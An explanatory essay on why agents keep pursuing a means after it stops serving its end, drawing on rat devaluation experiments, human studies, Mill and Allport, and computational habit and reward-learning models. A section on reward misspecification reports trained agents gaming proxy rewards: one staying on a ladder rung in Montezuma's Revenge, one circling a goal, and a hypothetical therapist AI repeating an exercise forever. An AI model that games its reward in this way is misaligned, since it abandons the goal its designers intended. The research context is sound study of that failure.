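# Why an agent keeps pursuing a means that has become useless: terminal goal, habit or cached value

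## Means, ends and the devaluation test

An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives their results, such as a rat, a person or a computer program learning a game. Agents seek many things as means to something else, called the end. A commuter buys tickets in order to ride a train, and she stops if the railway shuts the line, but some agents would keep buying them. Persistence is the continued pursuit of a means after it has stopped serving its end. Psychologists have studied it in rats since at least 1981 and later in people, and researchers have more recently begun to look for it in artificial agents. It has several possible causes, which can produce identical behavior.

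### Terminal and instrumental goals

Philosophers and AI researchers usually distinguish means from ends in terms of goals. An agent values a terminal goal for its own sake, and pursues an instrumental goal only because it expects that goal to serve another. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a trip to buy chocolate. You pocket your car keys so that you can drive to the supermarket, which has chocolate. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, so you take the keys out of your pocket and order a chocolate pizza.

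The keys still open the car. But the keys, the car and the drive each had value because of the next step, so they all lose it together, and you can work that out without making the trip.

Yudkowsky also gives a small formal model. The agent has a utility function U, which assigns each outcome O a number for how good it is, and a probability P(O | A) for each outcome given each action A. The expected utility of an action is

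EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes,

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. In his example a sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3. Penicillin appears nowhere in the utility function. Its worth comes entirely from the probabilities, and if the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, that worth would collapse while U stayed as it was. An agent that chooses in this way, by predicting the outcomes of its actions and evaluating them at the time of choice, is a planner.

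No real agent can calculate the expected utility of every available action. If state B reliably leads to a desired state C, an agent can save effort by treating B as good and aiming at it directly. Yudkowsky calls this shortcut a "leaky abstraction" because the agent has to discard the stored value and recompute expected utility when B doesn't lead to C. An agent that doesn't recompute will keep seeking B after it has stopped leading to C, even though B isn't in its utility function. People can't always tell by introspection whether they value B for its own sake, because, in Yudkowsky's view, the brain probably doesn't keep a full history of where its values came from.

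### How the test works

Psychologists studying conditioning faced a version of the same problem. A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever learns to press it readily. It may press because it expects the food, which makes the action goal-directed. Or the food may only have strengthened a link between the lever and pressing, which makes the action a habit. A habit is an action triggered by a cue because it was often performed in the cue's presence, whatever its outcome is now worth. As long as the rat is hungry and the food keeps coming, both accounts predict the same pressing.

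Devaluation pulls them apart. The experimenter makes an outcome worthless after the agent has learned to work for it, then sees whether the agent still does. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the agent to perform an action that earns some outcome.
2. Make the outcome worthless, away from the action, so that the agent never experiences the action leading to the spoiled outcome.
3. Let the agent perform the action again, but without showing it the results.

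The procedure goes back to Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food for free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. They then gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), describing this work in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

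When the lever was available again, but delivered no food of either kind, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls in both experiments. The controls had an aversion to the other food, and Adams and Dickinson checked in later tests that the two aversions were of comparable strength. A general upset or a new wariness of food would therefore have slowed both groups equally. The groups differed in whether the food they had come to avoid was the one that pressing had earned. The rats must therefore have learned something about which food the lever brought, and a simple link between lever and pressing doesn't include that information.

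Withholding the pellets in the third step makes the inference possible. If pellets had followed each press, a rat with nothing but a habit could have pressed, received a food it now loathed, and cut back because of that experience, so the experimenter would have measured new learning. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an example. Rats that had learned to avoid sucrose pellets pressed as much as untreated rats when no pellets came, but less once the pellets came back. A rewarded test alone would have made these rats look goal-directed. In the unrewarded test, an agent can adjust to the devaluation only by combining two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

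A drawback of testing without food is that rats press less over time whether or not the food has been devalued. The experimenter therefore has to compare treated animals with controls in the same unrewarded test, not just with their own earlier rates.

The second step can go wrong too. Experimenters usually devalue a food by feeding the animal until it has had enough, or by making it ill after it eats. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats had fifteen minutes with one food followed by an injection of lithium chloride, and on alternate days the other food followed by harmless saline, for five rounds. Fewer pairings may not be enough. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier work in which rats that became ill once after drinking sucrose still pressed the lever for it, unless they had tasted it again in the meantime. Apparently they had to taste it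 again to discover that they no longer liked it. Rescorla, whose experiments they also discuss, found a drop in responding without a second taste, and this disagreement led Balleine and colleagues to look at an action's position in a sequence.

Thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, pressing a lever and pulling a chain (half the rats in the reverse order), to get a sucrose solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride straight after the sucrose session, and eight received it six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the taste. In the unrewarded test, the first group performed less of the second action, the one closer to the sucrose, but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose a second time reduced the first action as well. When the sequence produced sucrose again, the rats that disliked it soon cut back on both actions.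 So the rats kept performing the action further from the sucrose for longer, at least after one bout of illness and in small groups.

A means can become useless because its end loses value or because it no longer helps bring that end about. Contingency degradation, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* sets beside devaluation, creates the second situation by giving the animal the reward whether or not it acts. A goal-directed animal then acts less. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* gives the classical definition of a goal-directed action as one that depends on both the current value of the goal and the causal link between the action and its outcome.

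### People and machines

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, ran the test on people, with coins in place of food. Ninety participants recruited online made 200 choices between pictures on a screen, some in a game for gold coins and some in a game for silver. Each choice cost 1 cent and might win a coin worth 25 cents. The coins went into two containers of limited size, and after training the experimenters announced that one container was full, so more coins of that colour would add nothing to participants' pay. Participants then had twenty more choices, ten in each game, with the results hidden. Anyone playing for the money should have stopped choosing in the game for that colour, because each choice still cost a cent and could no longer add to their pay.

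Scores clustered at two points. Many people answered every time for the good coins and never for the worthless ones, and many others answered equally often for both. The players who persisted did not seem to have missed the announcement. When given four seconds to grab coins from a display, participants took on average 5.4 good coins and 0.6 worthless ones, and how selectively people grabbed did not predict whether they persisted. In a second experiment, with 95 people, the two measures were related at the edge of statistical significance, so the check is good but not conclusive.

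The training phase also let Gillan and colleagues identify planners. Each picture usually led to one box and occasionally to the other. After winning by the unusual route, a person who follows how the game works should switch pictures to get back to the box that gave the reward, while a person who only repeats rewarded choices should choose the same picture again. Participants who showed more of the planner's pattern were more likely to stop working for the worthless coins.

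Even so, the test does not fully explain why someone keeps responding, as Gillan and colleagues point out. The person may have an unusually strong habit, an unusually weak ability to plan, or some of each. They may also have forgotten which action brings which outcome, a possibility experimenters try to rule out beforehand. In the vending-machine task of *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants tilt a machine left or right for different items. They must correctly answer six questions in a row about which tilt brings which item before the experimenters devalue anything.

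The design can be applied to artificial agents almost unchanged. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose training two identical copies of an agent with rewards, one briefly and the other at length, because long training tends to make rats insensitive to devaluation. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless, and tests both copies without feedback. Rat experiments cannot use identical animals, but if two copies of an agent differ only in their history, any stable difference between them comes from that history.

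### Two doors and a token

A small invented example helps lay out the explanations. In every round, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door gives a token, which the agent can swap at an exchange for a prize worth 8. The right door gives a prize worth 1 immediately. Over many rounds, the agent learns to take the left door. Then the exchange closes. The left door still gives a token, but the token can no longer be swapped for anything, while the right door still gives a prize worth 1.

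Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. The reward function assigns each state or event a number for how good it is in itself, which here is 8 for the prize, 1 for the payment and 0 for the token. A value estimate predicts the total reward that will follow from a state or action. While the exchange is open, a token has a reward of 0 and a value of 8, because the prize reliably follows it. If the agent stores that 8 from past experience and uses it without recomputing it, the 8 is a cached value. A policy maps situations to actions, and an agent following a stored policy acts without consulting predicted outcomes. Here the stored policy might be just "at the two doors, go left".

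Closing the exchange devalues the token, much as the full container devalued the coins. The left door still leads to the token, but the token is now worthless. A planner that knows this takes the right door on its next choice, without having to lose a round first. It predicts that left leads to a token and then to nothing, and that right leads to 1.

Suppose that another agent keeps taking the left door, giving up 1 every time. Any of these could be the reason:

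- It wants tokens, as a terminal goal, whether or not they buy anything.
- It has a habit or stored policy that sends it left whenever it is at the doors.
- It compares the doors by their value estimates, but its estimate for the left door is a stale one from before the exchange closed.
- It does not know that the exchange has closed.

"Wants", said of a program, means only that having tokens counts in its choices for its own sake. It implies nothing about feelings.

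All four agents score the same on a single visit to the doors, but they should behave differently afterwards. The agent that does not know the exchange has closed will stop when somebody tells it, provided that it can plan. A stale estimate ought to fade as the agent carries tokens to the closed exchange and gets nothing for them, though how fast depends on how the agent learns. A habit may last longer, but it needs its cue, which is missing if the agent is moved to another building where the tokens lie behind a curtain. An agent that wants tokens for their own sake will look behind the curtain, and it will keep collecting them even after learning that the exchange has closed. Better planning will make this agent better at finding tokens, whereas it should send an agent that is merely out of date to the right door sooner.

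## The means as a terminal goal

The simplest explanation for an agent that keeps taking the left door is that it wants tokens, meaning that tokens have their own term in what it maximises. Suppose the reward function gives the agent 2 each time it gets a token, on top of the 8 for the prize. While the exchange is open, the left door is worth 2 + 8 = 10. Once the exchange closes, the left door is worth 2 and the right door is still worth 1, so the agent keeps going left. Nothing it learns about the exchange will stop it, because its choice doesn't rest on a mistaken belief that the token will still buy the prize.

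If the right door paid 3, the same agent would go left while the exchange was open and right as soon as it closed. A planner with no interest in tokens would do the same, so stopping shows only that the tokens are worth less than the alternative, not that they have no terminal worth. In the coin experiment by Gillan and colleagues, each choice cost a cent, so a player who valued the coins for their own sake at less than a cent a try would have stopped along with everyone who was playing for the pay.

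An experimenter could measure how much the agent still values the tokens after the exchange closes by raising the reward behind the right door until the agent switches. This agent switches when the reward exceeds 2, while an agent with no terminal interest in tokens switches for any reward at all. While the exchange is open, they switch above 10 and 8 respectively. Closing the exchange lowers both thresholds by 8, so the experimenter can learn little from a steep drop in pursuit unless she also knows where it ends up.

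The agent values tokens, and the left door is only its current way of getting them. If somebody installs a machine that gives two tokens for a button press, the agent should start pressing the button as soon as it understands the machine, even if it has never pressed it before. It should also protect its supply of tokens. Suppose the left door will lock for good unless the agent buys a key, and ten rounds remain. Going left beats going right by 1 each round, so the key is worth up to 10 to the agent, although the tokens buy nothing. If the agent learns that the left door now gives blank discs, it should stop choosing that door at once. It still chooses a door based on whether it leads to tokens, even though what the tokens lead to no longer affects its choice.

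A slightly different reward function makes the agent hoard tokens. The agent receives 2 for every round in which it holds a token, and nothing extra for getting one. Swapping a token at once brings 8, while keeping it for five rounds brings 10. With enough rounds left, the agent will keep its tokens while the exchange is open and swap them at the very end, if ever. Its behavior therefore reveals the terminal goal before the tokens become useless.

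### Money and other acquired motives

People who hoard money are an old standard example of treating a means as an end. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people seem to want other things for their own sake. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people desire it for itself. Their desire to possess it is often stronger than their desire to use it, and keeps growing as their desires for the things it buys fade.

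The preference for possessing money over using it is the hoarding pattern just described. When the desire for money grows while the desires it served fade, the result resembles a naturally occurring devaluation test, since the ends lose their worth and the pursuit continues. But the test is loose, because a person who has stopped wanting to buy things may still want protection against illness and old age, which money still provides. Mill's evidence was also informal. He relied on self-observation, helped by observation of others.

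Mill thought a means becomes an end through association. Money regularly comes before satisfaction, until having it is itself satisfying and losing it is painful. The means has then become what he called "part of the end". He thought the same happens with power, fame and virtue, and he approved of it in the case of virtue. He held that a person should love virtue for itself, even on occasions when it doesn't produce the good consequences that make it a virtue. So he did not regard every case of persistence as an error.

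Mill also held that we can will from habit what we no longer desire. A person may keep doing things that he first did from some motive, sometimes without noticing until afterwards and sometimes against his own deliberate preference. Mill's account therefore allows for both a miser who loves his gold and one who merely keeps saving out of habit.

In *Hedonism*, the philosopher G. E. Moore thought that Mill broke down the distinction between means and ends by treating money as part of happiness. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, but coins are not in anybody's mind, so they cannot be part of a feeling.

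His objection distinguishes two agents that Mill's wording treats as one. One wants the coins themselves. The other wants the pleasant feeling of having them, so the coins are again a means, now to that feeling rather than to what they could buy. Both keep hoarding after learning that the coins buy nothing. If asked in advance, the first would refuse to exchange its coins for a convincing fake hoard, while the second would be satisfied with the fake as long as it never found out.

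In *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), the psychologists Lea and Webley give two explanations of why money motivates people so strongly despite having no biological significance. One is that people use money as a tool to get things that do matter biologically. The other is that money works like a drug, which motivates by imitating the action of a natural incentive. If money works like a drug, a person could want it beyond its uses without having slowly transferred the appeal of goods to it by association.

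Hsee and colleagues found in *Medium maximization* that even tokens people have only just encountered can shift their choices. AcaWiki's summary of the paper describes one of the experiments. Some students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio, and about three quarters took the shorter task. Others chose between six minutes for 60 points and seven minutes for 100. Between 50 and 99 points bought vanilla, and 100 bought pistachio, so the options were effectively the same, but more than half of this group chose the longer task. This does not show that the students valued points for their own sake, because the points could still be spent and the experiment did not test whether students would work for useless ones. Hsee and colleagues explain the result by an illusion that makes the option with the larger number look better than it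 is. On this explanation, the students misjudged the ends, and a student who noticed the mistake could correct it.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that the transformation of means into ends is a general principle of adult motivation, and that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. His examples include a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and, now a rich banker, longs for the sea more than ever. A craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money. A mother who first looked after her child for fear of the neighbours' criticism stays devoted to him after he becomes a criminal and a drain on her.

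He also listed experiments, and these fit his conclusion less well than the stories do:

- Rats that had learned an action when hungry often performed it after eating their fill.
- Rats trained on a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one.
- Rats whose ears an experimenter had twice coated with collodion, an irritating film, were still making many extra cleaning movements a month after the experiment began, when a microscope showed no trace of irritation.

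The sated rats had in effect gone through a devaluation test, but a habit would explain all three results at least as well, since none of the rats had to find a new way to get anything. The banker is better evidence of a terminal goal, because he longs for the sea when it isn't there to prompt him. If he wants it for itself, he should be willing to make plans and spend money to get back. Allport stressed that a motive overcomes obstacles and selects the stimuli that suit it, which distinguishes a goal from a reflex. But behaviourists suggested that warm weather might prompt an angler in the city to go fishing because he had always fished in such weather, so a longing like the banker's may also have a cue that nobody has noticed.

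William McDougall, who traced motives to instincts, had raised a harder problem. If a means can turn into a drive, walking and dressing should become passions, because everyone has practised them endlessly. Allport conceded the point and narrowed his claim to skills that are still being learned. Such a skill supplies its own drive, but once perfected it becomes only a means again. Interests such as art and science last because nobody ever fully masters them. This answers McDougall's objection but fits badly with the rats, which presumably kept up actions they had already mastered. Allport needed a separate explanation for those cases, and habit is the obvious one.

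Mill and Allport make it plausible that people come to value former means as terminal goals, though neither had a test that ruled out habit. They also did not consider that a person may have found something new to enjoy. Allport's sailor, who first went to sea for the wages, may have come to love it for its beauty rather than because it once earned him a living.

### A small reward for the means

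Designers of artificial agents can put the means directly into the reward function. This is easy to avoid in chess. In *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) assigns 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position, so protecting the queen matters only when it helps the player win. In messier tasks, designers often add rewards for progress, because agents learn faster from frequent rewards than from one at the end. Designers may also have a program infer the reward function from human choices, but people often choose things for what they lead to. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy, and her assistant can't tell which from the choice alone.

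The example comes from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which calculates how much damage confusing the two can do. The model has three states: the common state, where the agent earns 0; the means, which the paper calls the instrumental goal, where it earns −1; and the end, where it earns a large reward M. When the agent tries to leave the common state, it reaches the means with a small probability ε at each step. From the means, it can move to the end in one step or stay as long as it likes. From the end, it returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

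With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values behind the paper's diagram, a full circuit takes 17 steps on average, with 15 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying at the means earns −1 per step, the worst any policy can do.

Now change the reward at the means from −1 to some number x and leave everything else alone. The circuit earns (x + 20)/17 per step and staying earns x. Staying is better when

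x > (x + 20)/17, that is, when x > 1.25.

So a reward for the means one sixteenth as large as the reward for the end is enough to keep the agent at the means permanently. The end is still available and worth 20, but each visit involves a long spell in the common state. Under the designer's original reward function, the agent now receives −1 at every step.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the point by giving the means a reward of M/20. With M = 20 that is 1. At these particular values the circuit earns 21/17 per step, or about 1.24, so a reward of 1 is too small to hold the agent. Their illustration needs ε below 1/19, which fits their assumption that ε is small. At ε = 1/100 a circuit takes 102 steps on average, so any reward above about 0.2 will hold the agent.

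They define the confusion itself with a formula. Let r be the true reward function and V the value function, which gives the total reward above the long-run average that an agent acting optimally can expect from each state. A proxy reward function r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. The scale and the constant make no difference to which policy is best.

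If the common state in the example is given a value of 0, the end has a value of about 18.9 and the means about 16.8. The means has a reward of −1 but nearly as much value as the end, because the end reliably follows it. Mixing in a little value therefore raises the proxy reward of the means a lot, and here the agent stays at the means permanently once β exceeds about 0.126. The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it shrinks as the end becomes more rewarding and harder to get back to. With M = 200 and ε = 1/100, it is about 0.015. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this model: if the degree of conflation stays above some fixed level, however small, the policy that is best by the proxy is the worst possible by the true reward once M is large enough and ε small enough.

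The paper also shows that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce complete conflation. A program shows a person pairs of short clips of behaviour, asks which is better, and assumes that the person compares the rewards inside the clips. But people may also consider what the last state of each clip will lead to. If they do, and each pair shows two single steps from the same starting state, the steps differ only in where they arrive, and people judge that state by its value. Given unlimited data that connect all the states, the program then learns the value function in place of the reward function, which is β = 1. In the three-state model with ε = 1/15, the resulting agent stays at the means for any M above about 1.08. With longer clips, the program learns a blend of the two functions.

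Some real agents seem to have treated a means as a terminal goal. In the extended version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Ibarz and others trained on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people. The player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned function rewarded being in a promising position and finishing the level would have ended the game. Another agent was learning to ride a bicycle and got a reward for moving closer to a goal, so it circled the goal indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that earns reward when a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for one minute. It might repeat that exercise forever instead of building up to longer ones, since a cured patient would no longer need the exercise.

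The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They expect trouble when states with high reward are hard to revisit and some states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit.

Unlike Mill's miser, these agents never sought the top rung as a means to the key. It was a means for the people who judged the clips, and their judgements made it an end for the agent. Evolution may have done something similar to animals. Researchers who study evolved reward functions use this idea to explain why the desires for food and play seem inborn, although both serve reproduction only indirectly. An inborn desire of this kind is a terminal goal of the animal, whatever purpose it evolved to serve.

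In the model, making the end worthless can also increase the agent's pursuit of the means. When M = 20, a reward of 1 for the means is too small to hold the agent there, so it keeps making circuits and passes through the means about once every 17 steps. If the reward of the end then drops to 0, the circuit earns 1/17 per step and staying at the means earns 1, so the agent settles at the means. An agent with a mere habit of moving on would continue past the means as before.

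The arithmetic describes a policy that maximises the proxy, which a trained agent may only approximate. The program on the ladder might be assigning value to its position at every step, or running a stored policy that earned reward in training. We can't tell which it is doing just from the fact that it stays there.

### Whether any persistent behaviour counts as a goal

Some people doubt that there is anything to settle. Their argument goes like this:

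1. An agent has a terminal goal if its behaviour maximises a reward function that contains that goal.
2. Every policy maximises some reward function.
3. So for any behaviour an agent persists in, there is a reward function that rewards the behaviour and that the agent maximises.
4. So whatever an agent persists in is one of its terminal goals.

If an agent's terminal goal is whatever reward function its behaviour maximises, then habits and stale value estimates are terminal goals too, because every policy maximises some reward function. Given any policy, let the reward be 1 when the agent follows it and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. An agent that goes left from habit therefore maximises a reward function that gives 1 for going left. A reward function that is 0 everywhere also works, since every policy does equally well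 under it.

The same behaviour also fits more than one combination of goal and competence. An agent that likes tokens and always chooses its best option behaves exactly like an agent that dislikes tokens and always chooses its worst. Anyone who infers goals from behaviour therefore has to assume something about how well the agent chooses. Reward learning from clips assumes that people choose by the rewards in front of them, and the errors described in the previous section occur because that assumption is false.

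When we say that an agent wants tokens, we describe what it has done and also make a claim about what it would do in other situations. Suppose an agent has always gone through the left of two doors, where the tokens are. A reward of 1 for going left and a reward of 2 for every token both fit its choices. If the experimenter swaps what the doors give, and the agent knows it, an agent with the first reward function will still go left, while an agent with the second will go right. The swap doesn't distinguish a terminal goal from a cached value, however, because a planner with an out-of-date cached value for tokens will also go right, at least until it updates the value.

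Someone defending the claim that tokens are a terminal goal can revise the reward function after every result. After the swap, they can write one that rewards going left before the swap and going right afterwards. They can always do this, because step 2 holds for the agent's whole policy across every possible situation. But a reward function rewritten to match each result only restates the agent's behaviour and predicts nothing. The claim becomes testable when someone fixes the reward function using one set of situations and then uses it to predict choices in another.

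This reply leaves some ambiguity. Changing the doors can't distinguish an agent that loves tokens from one that hates them but always picks the option it likes least, because the two behave identically in every situation. Distinguishing them requires an assumption about the agent's competence or evidence about its internal workings. The difference doesn't matter for predicting whether the agent will keep pursuing tokens, but it would matter to anyone trying to give the agent what it wants.

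### Doubts about the distinction itself

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI alignment, accepts that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals can yield predictions but thinks it is confused. He compares goals with genes. One could call the genes for chlorophyll "terminal", since plants almost never lose them, and the other genes "instrumental", since they help pass the chlorophyll genes on. The labels would even be useful, because other genes do tend to change in ways that spread the chlorophyll genes. But plants keep the chlorophyll genes because those genes came early, many later ones depend on them, and replacing them without breaking the rest is very hard, not because evolution values chlorophyll.

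In Ngo's view, human values grow from a few early ones. We develop strategies for achieving these, and the strategies harden, or crystallise, and give rise to further strategies. We can describe the resulting goals by which have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. On this view, an agent keeps pursuing a useless means because other parts of its motivation have come to depend on it. Ngo grants that this leaves open what a person should do when her goals conflict. He tentatively suggests that goals can bargain with one another and form new compromise goals.

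Several people who replied to Ngo thought that he had described the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals without abolishing it. They argued that if some goals have power over others, the ones at the top look very much like terminal goals. One person said that she can keep asking herself why she is doing something until she reaches an answer such as "because it's beautiful", and that she could replace many of the steps leading to that answer without losing it. Another compared goals to a company's employees. Managers hire staff to help with a task and normally dismiss them when they stop helping, but some become hard to dismiss and start to influence the company's goals. The same writer asked why the founders would not prevent this if they could do so without any downside. Ngo's account might then fit agents of limited ability, but fit them less well as they become more rational.

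Others doubted that means harden into terminal goals as often as he suggests. Many people do a job for years without coming to love it, and people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, before it could have been a means to anything else.

Someone who eats spinach only for her health will stop valuing it if she stops believing that it is healthy, as with Yudkowsky's penicillin. An instrumental goal can therefore be mistaken, because the belief behind it can be false. A terminal goal can't be mistaken in that way, though it can conflict with other goals, as when people want chocolate while believing that they have a good reason not to eat it.

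This seems to me a good answer to the charge of confusion, because an experimenter can change what an agent believes about a means. It also doesn't require every goal to be wholly one kind or the other. The agent with the token reward has a switching point of 10 while the exchange is open, of which 8 depends on its belief about the exchange and 2 does not. Ngo could accept those figures and still deny that the 2 is a fixed feature of the agent. If he is right, the remainder should be larger when the agent has built more of its other strategies around tokens, even after all of those strategies have stopped being useful. If the remainder comes from a fixed term in the reward function, it should be 2 however many such strategies there were.

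## Habits and stored policies

An agent may keep taking the left door without valuing tokens, because the sight of the two doors is enough to send it left, whatever lies behind them. People often make similar mistakes. *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* (Collingwood, 2025) describes a driver who means to buy milk after work, starts drafting an email in her head and turns left for home. She still wants the milk and knows where the shop is, but neither affects the turn.

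More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed two laws that describe how a habitual response can be acquired. By his law of effect, actions that lead to reward become more likely. By his law of exercise, people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarded. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* applies both laws to a morning routine. Someone may make tea, shower and eat breakfast in that order because the order has served her well, or only because she has always done it that way.

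In the strict sense, a habit comes from repetition. A stored policy, the learned mapping from situations to actions that many artificial agents use, is usually shaped by past reward. The two also weaken for different reasons. An agent acting on either one doesn't evaluate the outcome when it acts, so it will keep working for a devalued outcome in a test without feedback.

### Overtraining in rats

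Adams, who ran the 1981 devaluation experiments with Dickinson, reported in 1982 that the result depends on practice. In *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, Oh and Collins summarise this and later work as showing that rats at first press a lever for the food, but after extended practice keep pressing when they no longer want the food.

*Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, reviews an explanation Dickinson offered in 1985. Training links pressing with food, and also links the lever with pressing. The first link drives the rat early on, and with repetition the second can drive it alone. Dickinson thought the balance depends on how closely the rate of pressing and the rate of reward correlate in the rat's experience. If every tenth press brings a pellet, pressing faster brings more pellets, but if a pellet becomes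 available once a minute and the next press collects it, extra presses earn nothing. Rats trained on time-based schedules like the second do become insensitive to devaluation sooner. Overtraining could have a similar effect, because a practised rat presses at a steady rate and so rarely experiences what happens when it presses more or less.

Later experiments complicate this. Collingwood reports that DeRusso and colleagues held the correlation between pressing and reward constant and still found more habit when the timing of the reward was uncertain. Garr and colleagues replicated the result. But when Thrailkill and colleagues varied whether a reward came at all, they found more habit when it came reliably.

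*Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, the 2025 rat study whose taste-aversion procedure appeared earlier, tested whether the rate of reward matters. Each of its three experiments used 24 rats and 15 training sessions. The rats had two levers, presented one at a time. In the first experiment, each lever earned a different food and was available for five minutes at a stretch, three times per session. Food became available every 15 seconds on average for the "rich" group. For the "lean" group, the average wait rose to 90 seconds by the fifth day. The rich group earned about 1,400 rewards and the lean group about 470, although both spent the same time at the levers. The experimenters then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods and tested them with no food available. The lean rats pressed less on the lever that had earned the food they now avoided, but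 the rich rats did not.

The second experiment reversed the totals by changing how long each lever was available. The rich group had each lever for about one minute at a time and earned 470 rewards, while the lean group had it for about 24 minutes and earned 1,400. This time both groups pressed less for the devalued food. So neither a high reward rate nor a large number of rewards was enough to produce a habit in these rats. The lean rats also spent nearly five times as long at the levers as any rat in the first experiment, and presumably pressed many more times, yet they stayed goal-directed.

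In the third experiment, both levers earned the same food, but at different rates. Devaluation had a stronger effect on the lever with the higher reward rate, even though that lever had produced only 235 rewards against 700 for the other. However, the rats also continued to press it more than the other lever after devaluation. The experimenters suggest that higher reward rates speed the growth of both goal-directed control and habit.

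Having two levers may have kept the rats from forming a habit. In earlier work by Kosaki and Dickinson, rats that could choose freely between two levers for two foods stayed goal-directed after extensive training, while rats that had one lever and received the second food without pressing for it formed habits. An agent that keeps trying both of its doors may therefore be unlikely to form a habit of going left.

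### A habit without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model in which habits grow by the direct strengthening of recent actions. Every action a has a habit strength H(a) in each situation. After each choice the model updates it, in Collingwood's notation slightly simplified, as

H(a) ← H(a) + α × (c(a) − H(a)),

where c(a) is 1 if the agent took action a and 0 if it did not, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The strength of the chosen action moves toward 1 and the strengths of the others move toward 0. Reward appears nowhere in the rule.

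A second system learns a value Q(a) for each action from the rewards it brings. An arbiter then combines the two into a drive,

D(a) = w × β₁ × H(a) + (1 − w) × β₂ × Q(a),

where β₁ and β₂ set the scale of each system and w is the weight on habit. The higher an action's drive, the more likely the agent is to choose it. The arbiter raises w as habits strengthen, and lowers it when rewards depend more on which action the agent takes.

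Suppose an agent has taken the left door twenty times in a row with α = 0.1. Its habit strength is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, for left and 0 for right. For simplicity, assume that the arbiter weights the two systems equally, that a full-strength habit counts as much as a prize worth 5, and that the agent always takes the door with the higher total. Then the exchange closes, and the agent knows it. The value system now assigns 1 to right and 0 to left, but habit adds 4.4 to left, so the agent still goes left.

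The agent receives a useless token, and its habit strength rises to 0.89. After twenty useless tokens, it is 0.99. The unrewarded choices strengthened the habit because each was another choice of left.

Suppose somebody locks the left door for five rounds, so the agent has to go right. The strength for left falls to 0.58 and the strength for right rises to 0.41. With the payment of 1 included, right scores about 3.05 and left 2.91, so the agent keeps going right after the door is unlocked. After only four rounds, it would have gone back to the tokens. Practice before the closure also matters. With these invented numbers, an agent that had gone left only twice would have switched at once, but three times would have been enough to make it persist.

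The full model does not need a locked door, because its choices are partly random and the arbiter's weight changes. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between action A, which paid off half the time, and action B, which never did. After 1,000 trials the payoffs swapped. The value system soon learned that B was better, but the habit kept favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

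The twenty useless tokens that strengthened the habit would nearly erase the preference of a policy that learns from reward. Collingwood describes the actor–critic method, in which a "critic" keeps an estimate V of the expected reward and an "actor" keeps a preference for each action. After each choice, both V and the preference for the chosen action change by α × (R − V), where R is the reward received. Suppose both start at 0 and the agent goes left twenty times for a prize worth 8. V and the preference for left both climb to 7.0. After the exchange closes, each unrewarded round lowers them, and after twenty such rounds both are about 0.9. The agent then starts trying the right door, where the payment of 1 exceeds V, so the preference for right grows.

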